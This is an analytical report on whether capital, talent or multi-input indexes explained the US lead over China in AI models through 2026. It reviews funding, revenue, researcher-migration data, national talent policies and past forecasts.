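Chinese start-ups are no longer short of money. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan, or about $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. This increase is the closest thing on record to an experiment on the role of capital. If a lack of money was holding these companies back, the American lead should shrink over the next year or two. It is too early to tell, because much of the money arrived after they had trained their current models.

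### Who earns it back

Developers that can't keep raising money indefinitely need customers, and the American lead in AI revenue is larger than the lead in capital spending. The six Chinese firms whose revenue Epoch AI studied (ByteDance, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax) earn about $11 billion a year from AI, roughly a tenth of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, so the true Chinese total is somewhat higher.

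Chinese developers have many users, but few of them pay, and subscriptions are cheap. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in 2025, similar to ChatGPT's 5%, but a standard MiniMax video subscription cost as little as 55 yuan a month (about $8), compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

Developers lose more revenue when they publish a model's weights, because anyone with chips can then sell the same model. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, and by mid-September 26 other companies were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. 张 also reports an estimate that about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. Open weights help Chinese models spread, but their developers have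 to find the money for the next model elsewhere.

Revenue is also partly a result of leading. Customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI more because their models are better, and investors value the companies by that revenue. The American advantage in money would probably have been smaller if American models had been worse, so not all of the gap can count as a cause of the lead.

### Money without researchers

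The Gulf states are the closest example of what capital does by itself. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and aims to be a world leader in AI by 2031. It had a great deal of oil money but few AI researchers, and it hired many from abroad.

In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud. By the usual formula for training compute, this took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later. Falcon was probably the best open-weight model of its day, and it scored somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on most tests, so money had brought the institute close to the leaders.

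Capital didn't buy the Gulf states a lasting lead. No Gulf developer has since produced a frontier model, and when Abu Dhabi's AI university released a reasoning model, K2 Think, in 2025, it built the model on one of Alibaba's. DeepSeek did far more with a similar amount of compute, although fifteen months of better methods explain part of the difference. The Gulf states were short of both researchers and advanced chips, which they have needed American licences to buy since October 2023, and either shortage could have held them back.

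Most Gulf money has gone abroad instead. JPMorganChase describes the region as one of the largest sources of AI investment and says it has generally favoured American firms. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX, for example, invested in OpenAI in 2024. Stanford's $285.9 billion is investment *in* American companies, so it includes money like this. Capital is therefore hard to use in forecasting which country will lead, because it moves to wherever investors expect the best companies to be. Governments have begun to restrict that movement. The United States limits American investment in Chinese AI, and in 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up whose founders had moved from China to Singapore.

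### The sell-off of autumn 2026

American funding depends on investors' confidence, which weakened in the autumn. At the end of October, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 index had lost $1 trillion in value, partly because of fears about plans by five technology companies to spend up to $828 billion in 2026. The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

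Funding has continued so far. In October the four largest spenders lowered the top of their combined plans for 2026 from $745 billion to $740 billion, and Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's cut to late deliveries by its suppliers, not a shortage of cash. Two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But the companies had settled most of their 2026 spending before prices fell, so their 2027 budgets will be a harder test of whether funding continues.

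Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle also have less of their own money to spend. They had $191 billion left after investment in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They borrowed a net $163 billion in those six months, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. A rise in borrowing costs would now slow construction much sooner than it would have two years earlier.

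A crash wouldn't necessarily help China catch up, because Chinese developers rely on share sales even more than American ones do. Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its yearly revenue in September 2026 and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one listed Chinese developer lost 40% of its value in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. At its peak, that developer was worth more than $127 billion, on revenue of $106 million the year before. The Chinese state would probably step in for some companies. State-backed investors and banks already supply over 60% of the money for chips and servers, and The Wire China (2026) reported in June that a national AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek. But Rhodium Group expects most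 state money to keep going to chips, so China's model developers would still have to find private investors in a falling market.

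## Did talent decide who leads?

In a 2019 sample of top AI researchers, 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2025 China's share had risen to 41% and the American share had fallen to 34%, yet American companies still had the best models. Having the most top researchers didn't decide who led, but skilled people help explain how Chinese developers stay close with far fewer chips, and why some American companies achieve more than others with similar resources.

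### How many experts were there?

In 2017 Element AI, a Montreal start-up co-founded by the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide could build machine-learning systems. Journalists and recruiters repeated the figure, although IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) pointed out that nobody knew how the company had arrived at it. In December 2017 Tencent counted 200,000 to 300,000 researchers and practitioners. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, Tencent also thought that industry needed millions, that China had a severe shortage, and that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the field.

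Estimates of AI talent differed mostly because they counted different people. Element AI's 2019 report counted 22,400 authors at leading AI conferences, according to TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) compared this with a count of 700,000 by the web-data company Diffbot, which included many people besides researchers.

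Analysts still disagree about how much AI talent the United States has. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors there. The research-data company Digital Science counts only 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

The early counts predicted a shortage of experts, and the pay offers described below suggest that there was one. But the counts included no prediction of which country the shortage would favour, so they are too vague to test as forecasts of AI leadership.

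### The case for keeping foreign graduates

In December 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET connected talent to national leadership in a published analysis of the careers of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates from American universities. About 90% of the foreign graduates took a first job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Chinese graduates were among the most likely to stay. But green cards were taking longer to get, and other countries were recruiting harder. The researchers warned that even a short period when other countries looked more attractive could have "long-term and potentially irreversible consequences", as Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019) reported.

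Zwetsloot (2021) wrote that the ability to attract and keep foreign talent was America's most powerful lasting advantage over China, and perhaps its only one. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned the same year that the United States might lose the competition for talent. It proposed green cards for everyone who earned a science or engineering PhD at an accredited American university, but Congress didn't pass the proposal.

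Kai-Fu Lee, by contrast, expected many competent engineers to matter more than a few elite researchers, and China had a large supply of engineers. In 2020 it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with about 500,000 in the United States.

### How the trackers count "top talent"

The best-known evidence comes from MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which is based on papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that rejects about three-quarters of submissions. For the 2019 edition, researchers sampled 675 authors and looked up where each had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. They used the country of the first degree as a stand-in for the country of origin.

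MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that the American lead depended on immigration. Two-thirds of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree abroad, most often in China. The think tank also calculated that if every researcher of Chinese origin left the United States, China's number of top researchers would more than double and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds.

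The think tank closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang took over the project for Carnegie China. The Carnegie Endowment published their edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. It covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025.

| Top researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Share working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
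| Share with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The editions aren't fully comparable. The new one relies on career histories that researchers entered on the website where they submit papers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). It covers the 40% of authors with complete histories, who may differ from the rest. For 2022, other accounts give 42% and 28% instead of 46% and 27%. These problems could move a figure by several points, but they can't plausibly explain a rise from 11% to 41%.

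The link between these figures and building frontier models is less clear. NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so "top talent" now covers a much larger group. The results also depend on the cut-off. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 25% of the strong work at the 2018 conference but only about 9% of the very best. In 2020, Element AI's founder stopped counting conference authors because the limited places no longer reflected the field's growth.

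The most serious weakness of counting authors is that it misses anyone who doesn't publish. An engineer who keeps 100,000 chips working together may never write a conference paper. Google employed the most of these top researchers in 2022, and Peking University employed the most in 2025. Either Google fell behind in talent or it let its researchers publish fewer papers, and a count of authors can't distinguish the two.

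### The Americans kept their researchers but lost the lead

The exodus MacroPolo imagined never happened. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. The United States still lost its lead in top researchers, because China trained many more and most of them never left China.

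Averages like this can hide the most important departures. One of the ten who went back was Yang Zhilin, who had earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot.

In 2019 MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* identified the brain drain as the obstacle to Beijing's plans. This was fair at the time, when only about a third of the top researchers who had studied in China worked there. Ma now says that good jobs at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot draw researchers to China, while tighter American visa rules push them away from the United States.

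China still attracts few foreign researchers, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In 2025 there were 30 top researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China. The last column of the table implies the same thing. If 57% of top researchers studied in China and 69% of those work there, they make up about 39% of the world total. That leaves about two points of China's 41% for people who took their first degree elsewhere.

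Zwetsloot's 2021 claim therefore held up in part. The United States can still recruit from the whole world and China can't, but this didn't preserve the American lead in researchers. It also wasn't the only lasting American advantage, since the lead in compute has lasted longer than the lead in researchers.

### The 89% fall

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The chapter behind this claim reports net flow, or arrivals minus departures, which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025 (12-month rolling averages). The drop could mean that fewer people came, more left, or both.

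The data also exclude talent in China, so they may miss many of the moves that matter most to this comparison. Even the peak was small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors already in the United States. A lasting fall would weaken American research over a decade or more, so it can't yet have affected who has the best models.

Carnegie's net American gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" only seems to contradict this, because it adds up moves made over whole careers rather than in one year. It is roughly the number of authors who work in the United States (34% of about 10,280) minus the number who took a first degree there (13%).

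Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a further obstacle, a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers.

### Who built DeepSeek's models?

Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the backgrounds of the 223 people credited on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a strong Chinese developer. Their Hoover Institution study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to find the past employers and universities of 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had at some point belonged to an American one.

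The Hoover Institution's update (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share of authors whose careers were entirely in China barely changed, at 53.5%. Of those who had worked or studied in other countries, 70% ended up in China.

Some of these matches are probably wrong, because many Chinese researchers share a name. The list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell company, which are unlikely places to find language-model engineers. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, but published accounts place his education and business career in China. Liang told 36Kr in 2024 that nobody behind the company's V2 model had returned from abroad.

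False matches would give some researchers foreign careers they never had, so the true share of home-grown researchers is probably higher than 55%. They would also credit some researchers with other people's papers, which weakens the finding that those with American experience were the most accomplished, because that finding rests on citation counts.

DeepSeek's staff don't fit Lee's picture of an army of ordinary engineers very well. The V3 paper credits 148 people for research and engineering, and others for labelling data and running the business. DeepSeek's researchers were much like OpenAI's: the median author on its first five papers had 249 citations, against 338 for the 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1. Lee's claim held up in part, because China's large supply of trained engineers let its companies adopt new methods quickly. But the companies at the frontier, in both countries,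 compete fiercely for a small number of people.

### What the pay offers mean

Top researchers could already earn seven-figure pay in 2018. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that summer that one 24-year-old had accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards for 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Chinese AI and chip companies are now also giving their engineers shares to keep them.

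These sums depend on compute as well as on the scarcity of talent. A package of $250 million over four years costs about $63 million a year. Meta plans to spend around $140 billion in 2026, so the researcher is worth the money if he makes the equipment it buys 0.05% more productive. The same person would be worth far less to a company with a thousandth of the hardware. We would therefore expect high pay if talent and compute each make the other more valuable.

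Hiring stars didn't put Meta in front. By December 2026 it hadn't taken first place on any of the broad rankings described earlier.

### Canada and Britain

Canada and Britain are good tests because both had leading researchers and adopted national policies on AI talent early. If talent decided leadership, both should have kept a share of frontier AI development.

Canada had a strong start in AI talent. Geoffrey Hinton and two students built AlexNet at the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio taught in Montreal, and Richard Sutton worked in Alberta. In March 2017 the Canadian government launched a national AI strategy, with C$125 million to attract and keep researchers, mostly through institutes in those three places. Canada still has more AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people than the United States, 76 to 65, according to Stanford HAI.

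Most of the companies that profited from this work are American. Google bought the start-up that Hinton and his students formed, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017 and closed it in 2023. Element AI reported in 2019 that more AI talent was leaving Canada than arriving, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*. ServiceNow, an American software company, bought Element AI the following year. Canada's best-known language-model developer, Cohere in Toronto, has concentrated on models for businesses.

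Britain kept more of its AI talent than Canada did. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but left it in London. After a review in 2017, the British government promised 1,000 new PhD places in AI. In 2025, Britain gained slightly more AI researchers than it lost (a net flow of +5.2), while Canada lost more than it gained (−7.1).

Google merged DeepMind with its main Californian AI team in 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Gemini models is British work. A large part of a frontier developer is based in Britain, but its American parent owns it and supplies the chips. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes Britain's share of the world's AI researchers as small.

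| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 50 |
| Britain | 34,370 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 1 |

The British figure for models is probably too low because of the way Google's models are credited. For Canada, the gap in researchers is sevenfold, but the gap in notable models is 50-fold. Neither the Gulf states, which had money but few researchers, nor Canada, which had researchers but much less money, produced a lasting frontier developer. The Canadian government seems to have concluded that researchers alone were not enough. In 2024 it announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power.

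### What remains of the case for talent

Small groups did produce the advances that everyone else relied on. AlexNet had three authors, and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had eight. ResNet, a way to train much deeper networks, had four, who worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The paper describing it is the most cited of the century so far. Its lead researcher, He Kaiming, is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

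But ResNet also shows why a brilliant team gives its country little lasting advantage. The team worked for an American company and published its method, which developers everywhere then used. Keeping a method secret helps only for a while, as DeepSeek showed when it matched o1 within four months.

The argument for talent is stronger for companies than for countries. The first two people listed on the GPT-3 paper and the first two on OpenAI's scaling-laws paper all left to help found Anthropic in 2021. Five years later Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index, although it had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. A few people can take a large part of a company's advantage with them when they leave, but these people stayed in the same city, so the country's position didn't change.

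The best remaining evidence that talent affects which country leads is that China trails the United States by less than you would expect from its chips. The spread of better methods can explain much of this, but only if Chinese developers have engineers who understand a new method and can rebuild it from a short paper or hints. China had few such people at the top level in 2019 and has many now. The American lead in models shrank over roughly the same period, as you would expect if talent mattered.

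Other changes happened at the same time, including open publication, distillation and a surge of investment in Chinese start-ups, so nobody can say how many months of the catch-up were due to the researchers. South Korea's record suggests that talent isn't enough by itself. The country keeps 77% of its top researchers, a larger share than China, and its technical university KAIST ranks third in the world in the Carnegie count, yet South Korea is a distant third in notable models.

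The strong forecast that talent would decide who leads was wrong, since China passed the United States in top researchers but not in models. CSET and MacroPolo were partly right to warn that the American lead in researchers could disappear. It did, but mainly because China trained and kept more of its own people. This may still affect who leads in models, because many people who publish conference papers are students, and those now in China will do most of their work in the 2030s, unless AI systems are doing most of the research by then.

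## Did reports that weighed several inputs do better?

Analysts who weighed several inputs described the competition better than forecasters who focused on data, and every index they published between 2018 and 2020 put the United States ahead of China. But most of them made no prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. Combining the inputs into one score also hid how much the shortage of chips would matter, and the two reports that explained that shortage best gave no overall score.

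### How the indexes worked

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, built the earliest of these indexes in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He compared the two countries on hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector, estimating each country's share of the world total in each area and averaging the four shares. China's hardware score of 5.8, for example, was the average of its 4% share of semiconductor production and its 7.6% share of the money raised by makers of reprogrammable chips. He weighted the inputs equally, noting that a survey of AI experts had found no agreement on which mattered most.

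The Center for Data Innovation's August 2019 report, *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019), compared China, the United States and the European Union in the six categories mentioned earlier. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot divided 100 points among 30 measures according to their own judgement of each measure's importance, then split the points for most measures in proportion to what each region had. Supercomputers, for example, were worth 2 points. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest machines, the United States 116 and the EU 92, so China got 1.0 point, the United States 0.5 and the EU 0.4.

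Four months later the British news company Tortoise Media ranked 54 countries on about 150 indicators in its Global AI Index. The United States scored 100 and China 58.3 (Zhang, *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race*). The index's director, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, said that talent, research and investment counted most, but she gave no percentages (Zicari, 2020, *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*). The weights in the table are for the 2023 edition and come from *Global AI Index in a Glance*, an article on the blog IP Wave.

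| Index | Components and weights | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, March 2018 | Hardware, data, research, commercial sector: 25% each | 33 | 17 |
| Castro and colleagues, August 2019 | Data 25%, commercial development 25%, talent 15%, research 15%, adoption 10%, hardware 10% | 44.2 | 32.3 |
| Tortoise, December 2019 | Research 26%, commercial ventures 24%, talent 15%, development 14%, infrastructure 11%, operating environment 6%, government strategy 4% (2023 weights) | 100 | 58.3 |

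The totals aren't comparable across rows, because Ding's are shares of the world, the Center's are shares among three regions, and Tortoise gives the leader a score of 100.

### The right order for doubtful reasons

The Center ranked the United States first, China second and the EU third, with 23.5 points. The three have since ranked in the same order for producing notable models. But China placed second because of data and adoption, which supplied 19.3 of its 32.3 points. In the other four categories, the EU beat China by 16.8 points to 13.0. Data of the kind the Center counted, such as broadband subscriptions and mobile payments, explains little about who builds good language models, so the ranking held up in part. When Castro and colleagues adjusted the scores for workforce size, the EU ranked second and China third.

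Hardware was worth 10 points, less than half as much as data. China earned 1.7 of its 2.5 hardware points from the two measures of supercomputers. Without them, the United States would have led in hardware by 4.5 points to 0.8. Ding had already cited a physicist's warning that excellence in traditional supercomputers might not matter much if other countries built machines designed for AI.

Castro and colleagues wrote that the order "could change in coming years". ITIF (2019), the think tank that the Center for Data Innovation belongs to, said that China was poised to challenge American dominance. In a 2021 update, the Center expected China to "eventually close the gap" unless American policy changed. These predictions are too vague to test because none of them gave a date.

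Tortoise did give a date for China overtaking the United States. Mousavizadeh told Zicari that experts predicted it would happen, on current growth, in five to ten years, or between December 2024 and December 2029. Later editions of the index suggest this was far too early. China's score rose from 58.3 in 2019 to 62 in 2023, about one point a year. At that pace it would need about 40 more years to reach the US score of 100. This comparison is rough, because Tortoise had cut the number of indicators to 111 by 2023. The forecast could still come true by December 2029, but nothing so far supports it.

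Tortoise ranked Britain third and Canada fourth. Britain has Google DeepMind, but Canada has no frontier developer and ranked high because the index gave so much weight to talent and research.

### Changing the weight on hardware

Ding used his index to test a claim by Qi Lu, Baidu's chief operating officer, that China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere. He concluded that data would have to be over four times as important as each of the other inputs for China to tie with the United States, but his equation gives 5.2 times. He multiplied the data score by *x*, divided the other scores by *x*, and found a tie at *x* = 2.29. This makes data *x*² times as important as each other input and gives it 64% of the total weight. Kai-Fu Lee never put a number on his belief that data was decisive, but on Ding's scores, data would need at least this much weight for him to be right.

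The same test works for hardware. Ding's published scores were:

| Input | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |

If hardware gets a weight *w* and the other three inputs share the rest equally, a country's total is

*w* × hardware + (1 − *w*) × average of the other three.

The other three average 20.9 for China and 28.0 for the United States, which gives these totals:

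| Weight on hardware | China | United States | Gap | US score as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.9 | 28.0 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 25% (Ding's choice) | 17.1 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 13.4 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 9.6 | 41.6 | 32.1 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 5.8 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 8.0 |

The United States leads at every weight, so getting the order right was no sign that an analyst had understood which input mattered. The size of the lead, however, depends almost entirely on the weight. Each extra ten percentage points on hardware adds about 3.3 points to the gap. (The eightfold lead in the last row looks like the sevenfold gap in compute in 2026, but that is a coincidence, since Ding measured chipmaking and not the chips that each country owned.)

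Mousavizadeh told Zicari that Tortoise's tests had shown the weights to matter little compared with the data. In Ding's index, the weights have little effect on the order of the countries, but they do affect the gap between them. Similarly, if hardware had counted for 25 points and data for 10 in the Center's index, the American lead over China would have been about 19 points instead of 12.

### Inputs that can't replace one another

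Whatever the weights, an average lets a country make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. On Ding's index, China could have lost its entire chip industry and kept the same total by raising its share of the world's mobile phone users from 20% to 25.8%. A developer can't replace missing chips with more phone users, and under the scaling laws even extra text is of little use without more compute.

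One common remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. With four inputs, the total is the fourth root of their product (the geometric mean), so a very low score in one sharply lowers the total. The United Nations made this change to its Human Development Index in 2010, so that a high income could no longer fully offset poor health.

The remedy backfires when applied to Ding's scores. China gets 15.0 and the United States 25.0, which shrinks the American lead from 1.9 times to 1.7 times. The United States also has a very low score, 5.5 for data, which Ding measured by counting mobile phone users. Without that measure, the totals are 13.6 and 41.4, a threefold lead. A formula that gives extra weight to shortages is only as reliable as the analyst's judgement about which shortages are real, which is what the forecasters were arguing about.

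The inputs can also be partly replaced. Better methods have saved a great deal of compute, and Chinese developers have relied on them. An index that scored each country by its scarcest input would therefore be wrong as well. On Ding's figures, it would put China ahead by 5.8 to 5.5.

Ding's index didn't fully reflect his own views. He thought chips might be the most difficult part of China's AI plan, because they cost so much at the start and take so long to develop. He noted that China depended on foreign companies for graphics chips, the best kind for training, and wrote that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all". He also thought data might matter less in future. His hardware prediction has held up for more than eight years, although export controls have since added an obstacle he didn't mention.

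### Two reports without a score

Gregory Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met officials, military researchers and company executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) he listed four weaknesses that China's leaders saw in their own AI sector:

- **Top talent.** A study by Tsinghua University had found only 977 of the world's top AI researchers in China, which put it eighth.
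- **Technical standards.** Companies that own patents essential to a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it, and Chinese companies had historically held few.
- **Software platforms.** None of the most popular toolkits for building AI systems came from China. The face-recognition company SenseTime had its own, called Parrots, but no Chinese computer scientist Allen met outside the company had heard of it.
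- **Semiconductors.** American chips and other parts made up about 35% of the cost of materials in drones from DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the consumer market. The telecoms company ZTE had come close to bankruptcy when Washington cut off its supplies.

The shortage of top talent has largely disappeared, as the Carnegie figures show, and anyone could download most of the popular toolkits for free. The weakness in semiconductors remains.

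Allen also predicted that, outside military uses, national competition in AI would probably centre on the semiconductor industry. He reasoned that large amounts of data from one field are useless in another, that simulations could generate some data, and that computing power often limited the most advanced research. This forecast held up for the reasons he gave. A year later, he advised Pentagon managers that the right data was usually the key to an ordinary project.

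He was too hopeful about China's own AI chips. He called their prospects strong because Google's first AI chip had far outperformed the graphics chips of its time, even though Google used an older manufacturing process that was already widely available in China. But that chip only ran models that had already been trained. Since then, the best chips for training have come from the newest factories, which is a large part of why Huawei's output remains so far behind Nvidia's.

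Allen's most testable claim was that by February 2024, within five years of his writing, China would probably secure an advantage in many AI application markets and at least narrow the gap in many kinds of semiconductor. The part about applications is too vague to score. The gap didn't narrow for the most advanced chips. In 2019 China's best manufacturer, SMIC, was introducing a process that Intel and Samsung had reached five years earlier. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, again five years after TSMC had supplied such chips to Apple and Huawei. Allen had made an exception for a major change in American policy. The restrictions of 2020 and 2022 arguably qualify, although he was thinking of measures to make the United States more competitive.

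In January 2020 Imbrie and colleagues reviewed the same inputs, along with education, immigration and research networks, without weighting or scoring them. They called American strength in chips a major near-term advantage and pointed to chokepoints in the supply chain, stages that a few companies in the United States or allied countries control. Their example was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that almost stopped production after the US government cut off its supply of equipment in 2018.

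Imbrie and colleagues offered the most useful rule in any of these reports. They noted that China had usually found a way round US restrictions quickly when the restricted product had substitutes, and expected it to struggle when there was no comparable substitute. This has held up well. Chinese developers got round the limits on the H100 with the H800, the H20 and rented chips, but China still has no substitute for ASML's EUV machines. Imbrie and colleagues also observed that Chinese AI chips had mostly succeeded at running trained models, while training still depended on Nvidia. That remained largely true in 2026.

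Their warning that overusing export controls could help foreign competitors or drive American companies abroad is harder to judge. Huawei has gained a protected home market but has taken little of Nvidia's business outside China.

### Have the indexes improved since?

Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, gave the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. They scored each indicator against fixed high and low values. This improves on the Center's method, in which a region's score could fall just because another region had grown. They also gave 15% of the weight to technical performance, including the quality of frontier models.

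Li and Yin still added up scores on seven dimensions, none of which was hardware or compute, an odd omission three years after the export controls of 2022. Policy and governance accounted for 3.6 points of the American lead of 8.7, more than the 2.9 from technical performance. Li and Yin acknowledged that their index didn't fully capture the surge in large general-purpose models in 2024. They made no forecast that could be scored.

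Their most useful addition was a breakdown of China into seven regions. The areas around Shanghai, Beijing and Guangdong scored 40.0, 35.9 and 28.4, and none of the other four scored more than 11. China's national total therefore mostly reflects three coastal regions.

The 2026 index from WITSA, an international association of technology industry bodies, combines seven scores into one for each of 128 economies. WITSA concludes that compute is now among the capabilities that differ least between economies, and that the ability to form companies differs more. This is hard to reconcile with the United States having seven times China's share of compute. But most of the 128 economies have never produced a frontier model, so the differences among them are weak evidence about the United States and China.

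## What does this record say about forecasts made now?

Five problems recur in the forecasts of 2016 to 2020. Some forecasters assumed the current method would last, as Kai-Fu Lee did when he expected applying deep learning to matter more than new breakthroughs. Some counted what a country had plenty of instead of what was scarce, as the Center for Data Innovation did when it gave data 25 points and hardware 10. Some gave no date or measure, as the same think tank did in 2021 when it wrote that China would "eventually close the gap". Some had a stake in the answer, like Qi Lu, who said China's data would outweigh its weaknesses while he was helping to run Baidu. Many ignored that developers can turn one input into another, even after AlphaGo Zero had used computing power to make its own training data.

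If a forecaster stands to gain from being believed, that is a reason to check the forecast, but it is poor evidence that the forecast is wrong. OpenAI wanted investors when it said in 2019 that its work would take billions of dollars, and it was right.

All five mistakes come from one contest between two countries over about eight years, which is weak evidence for general rules. At least four inputs could explain its one outcome so far, an American lead of some months in models, and a single outcome can't show how much each input contributed. On Ding's 2018 scores, for example, the United States came out ahead whatever weight hardware got. Export controls also changed the contest halfway through. The mistakes are therefore more useful for questioning a new forecast than for predicting whether it will fail.

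### A trend line that reached zero on 3 December

The date given in one recent forecast has already arrived. In mid-2026, a chart circulating on social media showed open-weight models steadily catching up with closed ones. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, rebuilt it from the Artificial Analysis index for the blog of Doubleword, an AI company. The capability lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to the trend reached zero around 3 December 2026.

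Open-weight models did not catch up that week. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the leader 65 points, 18 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. On Raschka's scale, Kimi was 93 days behind. The leader's nearest rivals were also closed models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November, put GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59).

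Dborin had not believed the falling line either. When Dborin repeated the exercise on all 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis publishes results, the average lag was flat at just under five months. The flat trend proved more accurate.

The gap in points between the best closed and best open-weight models rose and fell all year. The April figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the September figures come from a post archived by the newsletter The Code.

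| Date (2026) | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| October, old tests | | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| 27 October, new tests | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
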